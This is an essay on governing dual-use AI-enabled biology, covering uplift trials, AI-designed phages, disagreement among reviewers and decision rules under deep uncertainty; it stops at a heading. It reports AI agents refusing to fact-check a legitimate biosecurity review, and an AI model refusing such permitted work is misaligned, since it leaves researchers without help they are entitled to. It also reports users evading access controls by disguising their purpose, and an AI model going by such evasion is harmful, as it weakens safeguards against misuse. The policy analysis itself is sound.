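# Governing dual-use AI-enabled science when experts disagree about the risk

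## What is dual-use AI-enabled science, and why is it hard to govern?

Dual-use research has a useful purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Studies of how a virus spreads, for example, can guide a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. AI-enabled science uses AI models for tasks that scientists used to do by calculation, reading or trial and error, such as predicting a protein's shape, proposing a molecule, writing a DNA sequence or planning an experiment. Where the two overlap, a tool that helps one laboratory find a medicine may help someone else make a toxin or a pathogen. Most known cases come from biology, and a few from chemistry.

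Biosafety is protection against accidental exposure to, or release of, dangerous biological material, for example through a torn glove. Biosecurity is protection against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of such material or of dangerous biological information. One measure often serves both purposes. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the example of controls on who may handle dangerous materials, which make theft harder and also keep untrained people from working with them. The report argues that the debate about AI has focused on misuse and neglected accidents, which are frequent though usually less serious. It predicts that AI will draw in more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that mean no harm but take few precautions.

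An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. It may be a method in a journal article, a dataset or a design on a hard disk. Decisions about information tend to be harder to reverse than decisions about materials, because a laboratory can destroy a vial but nobody can reliably recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Two kinds of AI tool

An AI-enabled biological tool is a specialised model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. A general-purpose model is a broad system, such as a chatbot, that can also answer scientific questions and plan work. In *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), Alex Lu and Anna Lewis of Harvard Medical School distinguish the two by their training data. They explain that OpenAI's GPT models are trained on human language, while a model such as ESM3 is trained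 on protein sequences and can then predict what a protein does or design a new one. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, does something similar for genes and whole genomes.

A biologist would use biological tools and general-purpose models for different jobs. AlphaFold, the best-known biological tool, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. A general-purpose model is more useful before and after that step, for searching the literature, suggesting a hypothesis or interpreting a result. Agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan, use memory and operate other software, are making this division less sharp. Biological tools are often awkward to run because the user has to pick the right one, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reports in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and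 Biological Tools* (2026) that agents can already do some of the selecting and operating.

AI already benefits scientific research. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US expert committee's assessment for the National Academies, reports that AI tools can produce thousands of candidate drug molecules in days, work that would probably take researchers years. The Frontier Model Forum cites a 2025 model that generated a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which opened a possible route to treatment. Work on protein design and structure prediction won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

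Drug discovery also supplied the case that first made many scientists take misuse seriously. Researchers at a US pharmaceutical company had spent years building models to predict toxicity so that they could discard toxic molecules. After the organisers of an international security conference invited them to talk about misuse, they ran an experiment on their own models and in under six hours had a list of 40,000 molecules that were likely to be lethal. The list included a known nerve agent and many new molecules predicted to be more potent than known chemical weapons. They published an account of the experiment in March 2022. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, quotes their reaction: "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade." They had not considered this misuse before, even though they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola.

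Lu and Lewis slightly overstate the result when they describe all 40,000 molecules as more toxic than the known agents. Evans reports this for only some of them. The toxicity was also only a prediction, and turning a predicted molecule into a usable one takes a good deal of laboratory work.

### Where AI speeds the work, and where the laboratory still limits it

Biological engineers describe their work as a cycle of four steps. They design a protein, genome or organism, build it (usually by ordering custom-made DNA and putting it into cells), test whether it behaves as intended, and learn from the data. Most projects need many cycles.

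The National Academies found that AI helps most in the design step and in the search for ideas that comes before it. AI also helps in the learning step, where models pick out patterns in experimental data. Building and testing have changed less. Facilities that automate them exist, but the National Academies describe most as expensive, suited to one type of task and dependent on a lot of human labour. The October 2025 update on AI capabilities to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that laboratories that run automated experiments for remote customers are increasingly useful, but that people are still essential for oversight and for carrying out the work.

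In August 2026, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported in *Science* on AI-designed viruses that show both halves of this. The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. Doctors would like to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (Kovac, 2026) cites official figures of more than 2.8 million resistant infections a year in the United States alone, which kill over 35,000 people.

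Before this project, scientists had been manufacturing the genomes of known viruses for years, and had studied ΦX174, the natural phage the team used as a template, for most of a century. The Evo models could already write DNA sequences, but according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), the use of Evo 2 had been mostly computational until then. The new step was to have a model write a complete genome and then test whether it worked. King and colleagues first posted their study, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), in September 2025, eleven months before it appeared in the journal.

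According to The New York Times (2026), the models generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers had DNA made for 285 of them, and 16 yielded working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than ΦX174. A mixture of the 16 quickly overcame *E. coli* bacteria that had become immune to the natural phage.

So designing genomes had become much easier than making and testing them. DNA is still expensive to make, so the team worked hard to choose which candidates to build, and then had to test each one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (2026), the phage researcher Simon Jackson noted that about half of the working phages had also picked up mutations, a sign that natural evolution had helped complete the model's designs. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist, found the low success rate reassuring, and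 put the risk below that of ordinary chatbots because nobody can expect a working genome straight from the model. His assessment of the present bottleneck is fair, and the same bottleneck limits a wrongdoer as much as a scientist. But it is a weaker guide to the future, because the bottleneck will shrink if success rates rise or automated laboratories get cheaper.

Such limits can change quickly. In 2025, a National Academies committee concluded that no available tool could design a virus from scratch and that no known dataset was sufficient to train one that could. Within the year, the phage preprint made part of that conclusion out of date. It did not overturn all of it, because the new viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones and nobody has shown that the same can be done for a virus that infects people.

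### Who can act, and when

A project of this kind passes through many hands, and at each stage somebody is in a position to ask a question or refuse.

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Funder, research institution | Review the risks, attach conditions, decline or stop the project |
| Training a model | Data holder, model developer | Restrict sensitive data, leave it out of training, test what the model can do |
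| Releasing a model | Model developer | Publish it openly, vet its users, refuse some requests, watch for misuse |
| Building | DNA supplier | Check the order and the customer before shipping |
| Testing | Research institution, operator of an automated laboratory | Require containment and training, halt an experiment |
| Publication | Journal | Have security specialists read the manuscript, ask for changes |
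| All stages | Government | Make rules, set conditions on public money, run or require tests |

The developers in the phage project took the most important precautions without being told to. They worked with a virus that cannot infect humans, and they excluded from the training data viruses that infect humans and similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised these choices to The New York Times and added that the team had no guidance on what to do. In a commentary that Kovac quotes, Hanke and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, said it was an open question how well excluding such data works as a safeguard once other people can modify the model.

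No one in the table can govern this research alone. A funder has no control over a company that pays for its own research. A DNA supplier sees an order and perhaps the customer's address, but not any chatbot conversation that came before it. Journals get involved late, often after a preprint has been public for months, as it was here. The Frontier Model Forum also concludes that no single entity can manage the risks of combining AI agents with biological tools, though as an industry body it has its own reasons to want the responsibility shared.

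### Why older oversight fits badly

The existing oversight system was designed around pathogens and the facilities that hold them. After the 2001 anthrax attacks and several contested publications in the same period, the US government wrote policies that, according to Evans, covered only pathogens and knowledge that others could directly misapply. Officials checked compliance against lists of known agents. A 1985 presidential directive had already exempted fundamental research from security oversight unless it was classified.

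The checks on DNA orders have a similar history. Edward You, who worked on them at the Federal Bureau of Investigation from 2008, describes it in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026). Officials wanted to know what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. They had the expertise to assess the orders and drew up lists of worrying sequences, but they did much less to assess intent. This work led to voluntary federal guidance in 2010, and the checks still follow its approach.

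Lists work for known hazards, but a genome that a model has just generated is not on any list, and experts have no agreed way to judge how dangerous it would be. "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Hanke asked The New York Times. Rules for laboratories have a related gap because design now happens on a computer, often long before lab work begins. Even the US research policy of July 2026 does not cover most purely computational work.

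Then there is copying. An institution can inspect its own premises and discipline its own staff. It has no such power over a stranger who downloads a model. Evo 2 is free for anyone to take, and other researchers had already adapted the phage team's model to new tasks by the time the *Science* paper appeared, according to Pappas (2026), in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*

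The hardest problem is that one model serves many purposes. A rule against keeping smallpox in a freezer barely hinders science because doing so has very few legitimate uses, but a genome model has a great many, and a request from a vaccine researcher can look exactly like one from someone planning harm. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous, which some scientists do to prepare for pandemics. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the difficulty of determining intent.

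The old controls are still useful. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Pappas that rules on laboratory safety, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens already exist, and that the task is to connect them to digital design. In the phage case, for example, the design was on no list, but the team still had to obtain physical DNA and grow viruses in a laboratory, and someone could have intervened at either step. Evans wants a far broader system that considers security throughout a project, but still calls the lists essential.

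### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who decides whether a project or a model may go ahead can err by allowing something that leads to a catastrophe or by blocking something that would have done a great deal of good. The first mistake may be irreversible, and everybody would know about it. The second is harder to notice, because patients do not learn of a drug that nobody developed. Blocking research may also make people less safe, since vaccines, treatments and outbreak monitoring depend on much the same research that causes the worry. The National Academies therefore recommended that US agencies keep funding vigorous research on infectious agents, and warned against treating a tool's capability as proof of someone's intent.

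Brian Hie, who leads the work on Evo 2, defends its open release on similar grounds. According to Stanford University, Hie accepts that bad actors could use modified versions, but argues that existing pathogens are easier to get and produce than AI designs. Hie also argues that tools like Evo 2 give people a powerful advantage against natural pandemics and better defences against man-made threats. This is a reasonable defence of the model as it stood in August 2026, but it gives little basis for judging later models, and the makers of a model cannot reverse an open release if the comparison changes.

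Lu and Lewis argue that the phrase "dual use" is itself a problem because it leads policymakers to weigh total risk against total benefit. Policymakers then try only to prevent the worst while interfering as little as possible, and assume that the benefits will arrive on their own, which they often will not. Companies have weak incentives to develop new antibiotics or treatments for ultra-rare diseases, so governments would have to pay for AI work in those areas. Lu and Lewis also want more people trained in both biology and computing, and public projects on the scale of the Human Genome Project, including a shared platform for biological data. They want governments to watch for useful applications that are moving too slowly, as well as for dangerous ones.

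They propose this in addition to safeguards. One of their suggestions, central testing of biological models against common standards, would serve both aims by showing which models are risky and sparing small developers the work of finding that out alone. Their argument gives officials options besides permitting or forbidding a model, but it does not settle whether a particular model should be released. They concede that hard choices will remain, and they would like the public to help make them.

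However, promotion also creates risk. More money and better tools will lead more laboratories to take on ambitious work, some of them for the first time. GovAI therefore expects more accidents, and recommends that funders, insurers and investors look at a laboratory's biosafety standards before they back it.

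## What do experts disagree about, and what does the evidence show?

Two well-informed people can disagree about whether to release the same AI model. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether chatbots help an untrained person do laboratory work. They may accept the same facts but hold different causal models, which are accounts of what could keep an AI's abilities from leading to a catastrophe. For example, someone who thinks attackers mainly lack knowledge will worry more about a chatbot that writes good laboratory instructions than someone who thinks they mainly lack hands-on skill. Or the two may agree about the danger but differ in values, because one of them would give up more medical research to make an attack less likely.

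More evidence would help with some of these disagreements. A good experiment can settle a question of fact, at least for the models it tests and until better ones arrive. Experiments can also narrow a dispute about causes by showing where people get stuck, but nobody can test the whole process from idea to epidemic to see which step fails. In disputes about values, research can measure how much useful science a safeguard blocks, but people still have to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

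### How much does AI help a beginner?

Most of the factual dispute is about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI tool than with the best alternative. A chatbot provides no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time.

Much of the early alarm came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), AI agents have since beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

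These scores describe a model working alone on questions that specialists wrote. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on eight sets of computer-based problems with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

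The study has weaknesses. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and everyone knew whether they had AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is shaky. But these flaws are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference between beginners with and without AI. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so many participants were not using the tools as well as they could have.

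*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work. Earlier bench studies had been short or had ten participants at most. This one had 153 participants from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading chatbots of summer 2025, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked independently on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used does not cause disease. Participants received training only in safety and the basics of using a chatbot, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The assessors did not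 know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the chatbot group also tended to get further through each task before stopping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

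The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on untrained people, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The team had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

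Many readers took the result as support for the view that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, checked that interpretation against the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

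If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 per cent, about twice what it had seemed. This is an upper estimate because nobody can know how the others would have fared with the right materials. Still, bad advice from the chatbots was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Poor manual skills would have held beginners back whatever the chatbot told them, but wrong answers become less of an obstacle as models improve. I expect a repeat with current models to find more uplift than the 2025 trial did, but I can only guess how much more.

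Developers also run their own tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test that Amazon ran on a model before release. In it, 527 people with a little scientific training wrote plans for a mass-casualty attack, about 140 of them in biology and the rest in chemistry, radiology or nuclear materials. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an earlier one. Amazon found no material gain in biology or any other area except radiology. It added safeguards there and retested the model before wider release.

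A modest but real improvement could fail that demanding rule. Amazon was also evaluating its own model, and the experts could grade only written material. Even so, the result is consistent with the others. AI helps beginners a great deal with well-defined problems on a computer, but the studies have found much less help with long practical tasks or complete plans.

### What about people who already have training?

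The trials tested beginners because a large rise in the number of capable people would be a new kind of danger. But a trained biologist can ask better questions, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one, so AI may make more difference to people who already have a laboratory. Evidence about these people comes mostly from what developers see on their own systems.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the five biological cases mentioned earlier. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that the users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. The work concerned infectious diseases such as bird flu, as well as new venoms and toxins. Anthropic counted about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

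One case shows how hard these judgements are. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a user who wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The project would study changes that could help the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread and escape immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Writing a grant application is ordinary scientific work and is unlikely to be the step that an experienced virologist finds difficult. A funder might also have turned the project down anyway.

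Another case involved a military institution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that nobody knows whether the research was meant for weapons. Anthropic acknowledged it could not be certain that any of the users intended harm. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are behind substantial dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. It concluded that developers will need to verify users and their institutions.

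The cases show that people with scientific training and something to hide are using these models. They don't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and described them as untypical. They also don't show how much Claude helped, since nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved without it. The biological cases involved older or smaller models than the company's most capable ones. Anthropic told The New York Times that its 2025 tests had found older models unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that its current models are better at complex science and so have tighter safeguards.

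### Which step holds an attacker back?

Experts who agree on how much uplift a chatbot provides can still disagree about the danger if they assign different probabilities to the other steps in an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to plan an attack, produce an agent and release it, and that the chances of success are 50, 10 and 20 per cent. The chance of completing all three steps is 1 per cent. A chatbot that made planning certain to succeed would raise that to 2 per cent, while one that raised the chance of production from 10 to 50 per cent would raise it to 5 per cent.

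GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends writing such numbers down, partly because doing so shows which premises experts disagree about. It models a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. States, or a terrorist group with anthrax, would need a separate analysis because they would have difficulty with different steps.

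A forecasting exercise built around the Boston trial gives some idea of how large these differences are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27 per cent of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. The virologists, who knew the bench work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent.

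The survey also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

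The result surprised most respondents but changed their view of the danger only a little. When they were asked to imagine a future trial in which chatbots made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median risk estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent. They evidently thought that bench skill was one obstacle among several. The estimates moved closer together in the second round, which suggests that evidence can reduce disagreement about causes as well as facts. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by then, and some may simply have moved towards the group.

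The same differences help to explain why reputable assessments sound so different. The National Academies' 2025 committee was fairly calm. It had found no tool able to design a virus from scratch, and it proposed an if-then approach for revisiting its conclusions as tools and data improved. Other scientists have been more alarmed. Bettelheim and Owens describe a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities that current models can design new viral shells and genomes and forecast how pathogens will evolve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work that found leading chatbots could accurately guide a user through recovering a live, disease-causing virus from purchased DNA.

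The committee's conclusions differ from the warnings partly because it reported before the AI-designed phages existed. It also looked mainly at specialised biological tools and whether they could produce a complete dangerous virus, whereas the warnings list separate abilities that might contribute to one, or concern chatbots that explain laboratory work. A model can have several of these abilities without anyone being able to combine them to produce a complete virus.

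The committee and Anthropic also apply different standards when evidence is lacking. The committee asked what anyone had demonstrated. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it called a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who were trying to develop such weapons. Both positions can be correct about the same model, since a capability that nobody has demonstrated may still be impossible to rule out.

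In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, a University of Virginia data scientist who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence, reviews the tests that developers and researchers use and asks how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. A benchmark score is informative about one step towards an attack, usually knowledge. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people want to cause mass casualties, whether they could get and use the materials, whether anyone would notice, and how well doctors and health agencies would respond. No benchmark provides those estimates, and a higher score does not change most of them.

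### What can a survey of experts show?

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of 111 national security professionals. The report describes respondents ranging from former under secretaries in the US government to retired flag officers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they answered between late April and mid-July. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work.

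Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent believed AI meaningfully increases, or within two to three years will increase, the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon. A speaker in the Institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* instead said that 70 per cent thought AI already does this and 33 per cent thought it will within two to three years. Those two groups must overlap, because the figures add up to 103 per cent, but on either account a large majority is worried.

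The speaker was surprised by how much these respondents agreed, having found less agreement among people who build biological models or have laboratory experience. This may be because each group knows a different part of the problem. Security officials have spent careers studying hostile states and terrorist groups, while biologists know how often experiments fail. The officials may also have read the same briefings, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than 111 independent judgements would be.

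A survey like this is good evidence of what influential people believe, and so of which policies they are likely to support, but it is poor evidence of how large the risk is. The virologists' forecasts of the Boston trial are a reason not to treat professional opinion as a measurement, even on a question close to the experts' own work.

### How much science is safety worth?

A majority of respondents to the Institute's survey also put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. This answer combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about what leadership is worth, so someone with the same estimate could reasonably tolerate more or less risk.

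Harvard's Belfer Center treats both excessive and weak regulation as dangers to national security. This puts both sides' concerns in the same terms, but it does not determine how many delayed treatments a given reduction in the chance of an epidemic would justify. The people who would benefit from the research are also not always the ones who would bear the risk.

Evidence can at least show how much safeguards hinder legitimate research. While finishing the review, Turner gave the manuscript and its sources to a group of AI agents to check its facts and figures. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the text by hand. This is one anecdote about a minor inconvenience, but a count of such refusals across many laboratories, with the time lost to them, would give policymakers information that the uplift trials cannot. Policymakers would still have to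 decide how much hindrance to accept.

### What happens when reviewers assess the same project?

In practice, a few people usually have to settle all these questions together for a single project, using a few pages of description. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) examines how consistently reviewers do this. In 2021, the researchers recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects each from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. None of the projects depended on AI, and none would have required formal review under US policy, which relies largely on lists. They were borderline cases, where a reviewer's judgement matters most.

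Each expert read a four- to eight-page file on a project and answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for reviewers. They then rated the overall dual-use risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight precautions, ranging from more training to stopping the work, they would recommend. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

| Project | What the team wanted | What might go wrong | Experts who would stop it |
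|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Use insects to spread phages that protect crops from bacteria | Someone could adapt the method to spread harmful viruses | 2 of 8 |
| Unusual amino acids | Build proteins from parts that living things do not normally use | Someone could design new toxins | None |
| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | The methods could strengthen other pathogens | None |
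| Psilocybin | Make a psychedelic drug cheaply for mental health research | Theft and illegal use | 1 of 8 |

The experts disagreed widely. Their risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five possible scores. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did, so experience had not brought them closer to agreement. Their estimates of the share of all current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

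They did not agree much better about what to do. Two experts picked at random would agree on about five of the eight precautions for the same project. They agreed 81 per cent of the time about whether to change or stop a project, because few experts wanted to do either. On the six milder precautions, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Experts who gave a project a higher risk score tended to recommend more precautions (correlation 0.49), but the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how many they recommended, and two experts who gave the same score could still recommend quite different precautions.

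The fungus project had the lowest average risk rating of the four, and no expert wanted to stop it. Yet the competition's organisers regard it as a near miss because the team had not addressed dual use at all, and the case led them to introduce new rules on gain-of-function projects the following year. The organisers' concern does not prove the reviewers wrong, since nobody knows the true risk.

Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk rating of 3.5 and experts gave it 1.8, perhaps because the two groups disagreed about whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem. A sentence in the instructions could clarify whether they do. The students also rated each project before and after answering the official questions, and their average scores hardly changed.

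Real review panels discuss projects together and can ask the researchers for more information, and both should reduce the spread. But a small panel may never hear the minority view. US policy requires at least five reviewers. If a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, as in this sample, the chance that a random panel of five includes none of them is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 per cent. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight opposed, the chance is about 51 per cent. These figures are rough because they rest on eight opinions per project, but they suggest that the decision on a project can depend on which institution reviews it, even though the public bears the risk in either case.

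Greene and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their first opinions privately before any discussion, so that confident colleagues do not influence them. They also suggest that reviewers state on the form exactly what harm they fear and how it would come about, because a score alone does not show whether two people disagree about a fact, a cause or a value. They raise the idea of a common, cautious limit on the risk the public should bear, based on the rules for nuclear power stations, though they concede that misuse of research is much harder to model than a reactor accident. Where reviewers still cannot agree, Greene and colleagues recommend making precautions cheaper, because a panel can require a safeguard that costs a laboratory very little without first settling how dangerous the project is.

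## How can a decision be justified without agreed probabilities or a consensus?

Burdensome safeguards, such as keeping a useful model from most of the scientists who want it, need a stronger justification than minor ones. Normally the justification would be that experts have estimated the risk and found it too high, but here their estimates differ too much to support that argument.

Specialists use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on the causal model or on how to value the outcomes. Economists use a narrower term, Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies it to cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Roulette, where the odds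 are known, involves risk, while John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the rules can give different answers to the same problem.

### One invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer has trained an AI-enabled biological tool and can release it openly, give some users access under conditions (managed access) or withhold it. The tool is either hazardous, meaning that it would substantially help someone trying to cause mass casualties, or harmless. The losses are invented numbers in arbitrary units, and they include both the harm from misuse and the benefits that patients and scientists miss.

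| Choice | Loss if hazardous | Loss if harmless | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Managed access | 20 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Withholding | 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The most familiar rule is to choose the action with the best expected value, which here means the lowest expected loss. An analyst multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. If p is the probability that the tool is hazardous, the expected losses are:

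- open release: 100p
- managed access: 20p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 15p
- withholding: 5p + 18(1 − p) = 18 − 13p

Open release and managed access have the same expected loss when 100p = 5 + 15p, at a probability of about 6 per cent. Managed access and withholding have the same expected loss when 5 + 15p = 18 − 13p, at about 46 per cent. Between those probabilities, managed access has the lowest expected loss.

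A biologist who puts the chance of hazard at 10 per cent and a security official who puts it at 40 per cent can both support managed access. If managed access were impossible, the biologist would favour open release and the official would favour withholding, because the break-even point between those two options is about 16 per cent. People who disagree widely about a risk may find it more useful to look for a third option than to argue about the probability.

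Sunstein recommends a similar break-even analysis to regulators when they can identify a range of possible outcomes. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator can go ahead without knowing the exact benefit. The method fails when the plausible range falls on both sides of the break-even point.

Critics of expected value object that the probabilities may mean very little. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, said that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Economists such as Milton Friedman reply that people's choices imply probabilities anyway. A developer who releases the invented tool openly is acting as if the chance of hazard were below 6 per cent. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities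 from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this does not mean the dogs understand the risks of traffic. Working out the implied figure is still worthwhile because it gives the developer a specific claim to defend.

Another suggestion is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. In the example, this puts the chance of hazard at 50 per cent, and withholding comes out slightly ahead of managed access, at 11.5 against 12.5. But if someone divides "harmless" into "harmless and useful" and "harmless and useless", there are three equally likely possibilities, the chance of hazard falls to a third, and managed access comes out ahead. The ranking has changed even though the tool has not, which supports Sunstein's view that the method is arbitrary.

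### Guarding against the worst case

The rule of minimising the worst loss, usually called maximin, requires no probabilities. The worst losses are 100 for open release, 20 for managed access and 18 for withholding, so a developer who follows the rule withholds the tool.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for anything above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. According to Sunstein, Stephen Gardiner later applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic. In one of Gardiner's examples, option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, while option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds.

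Many economists say that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes probabilities that nobody has. A more serious problem is that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate very large gains in health, safety and wealth, so Rawls's condition that the decision-maker cares little for gains does not hold. Precautions can also create dangers. If a withheld tool would have helped to stop a natural epidemic, withholding it also has a catastrophic worst case.

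Sunstein would keep maximin but first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the decision-maker gives up by avoiding it. Both questions can have rough answers even when the probabilities are unknown. In the example, withholding the tool reduces the worst loss by only 2 compared with managed access, and increases the loss by 13 if the tool is harmless, so the case for maximin is weak. It would be much stronger if misuse under managed access could still cause a loss of 90.

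### Precaution in proportion

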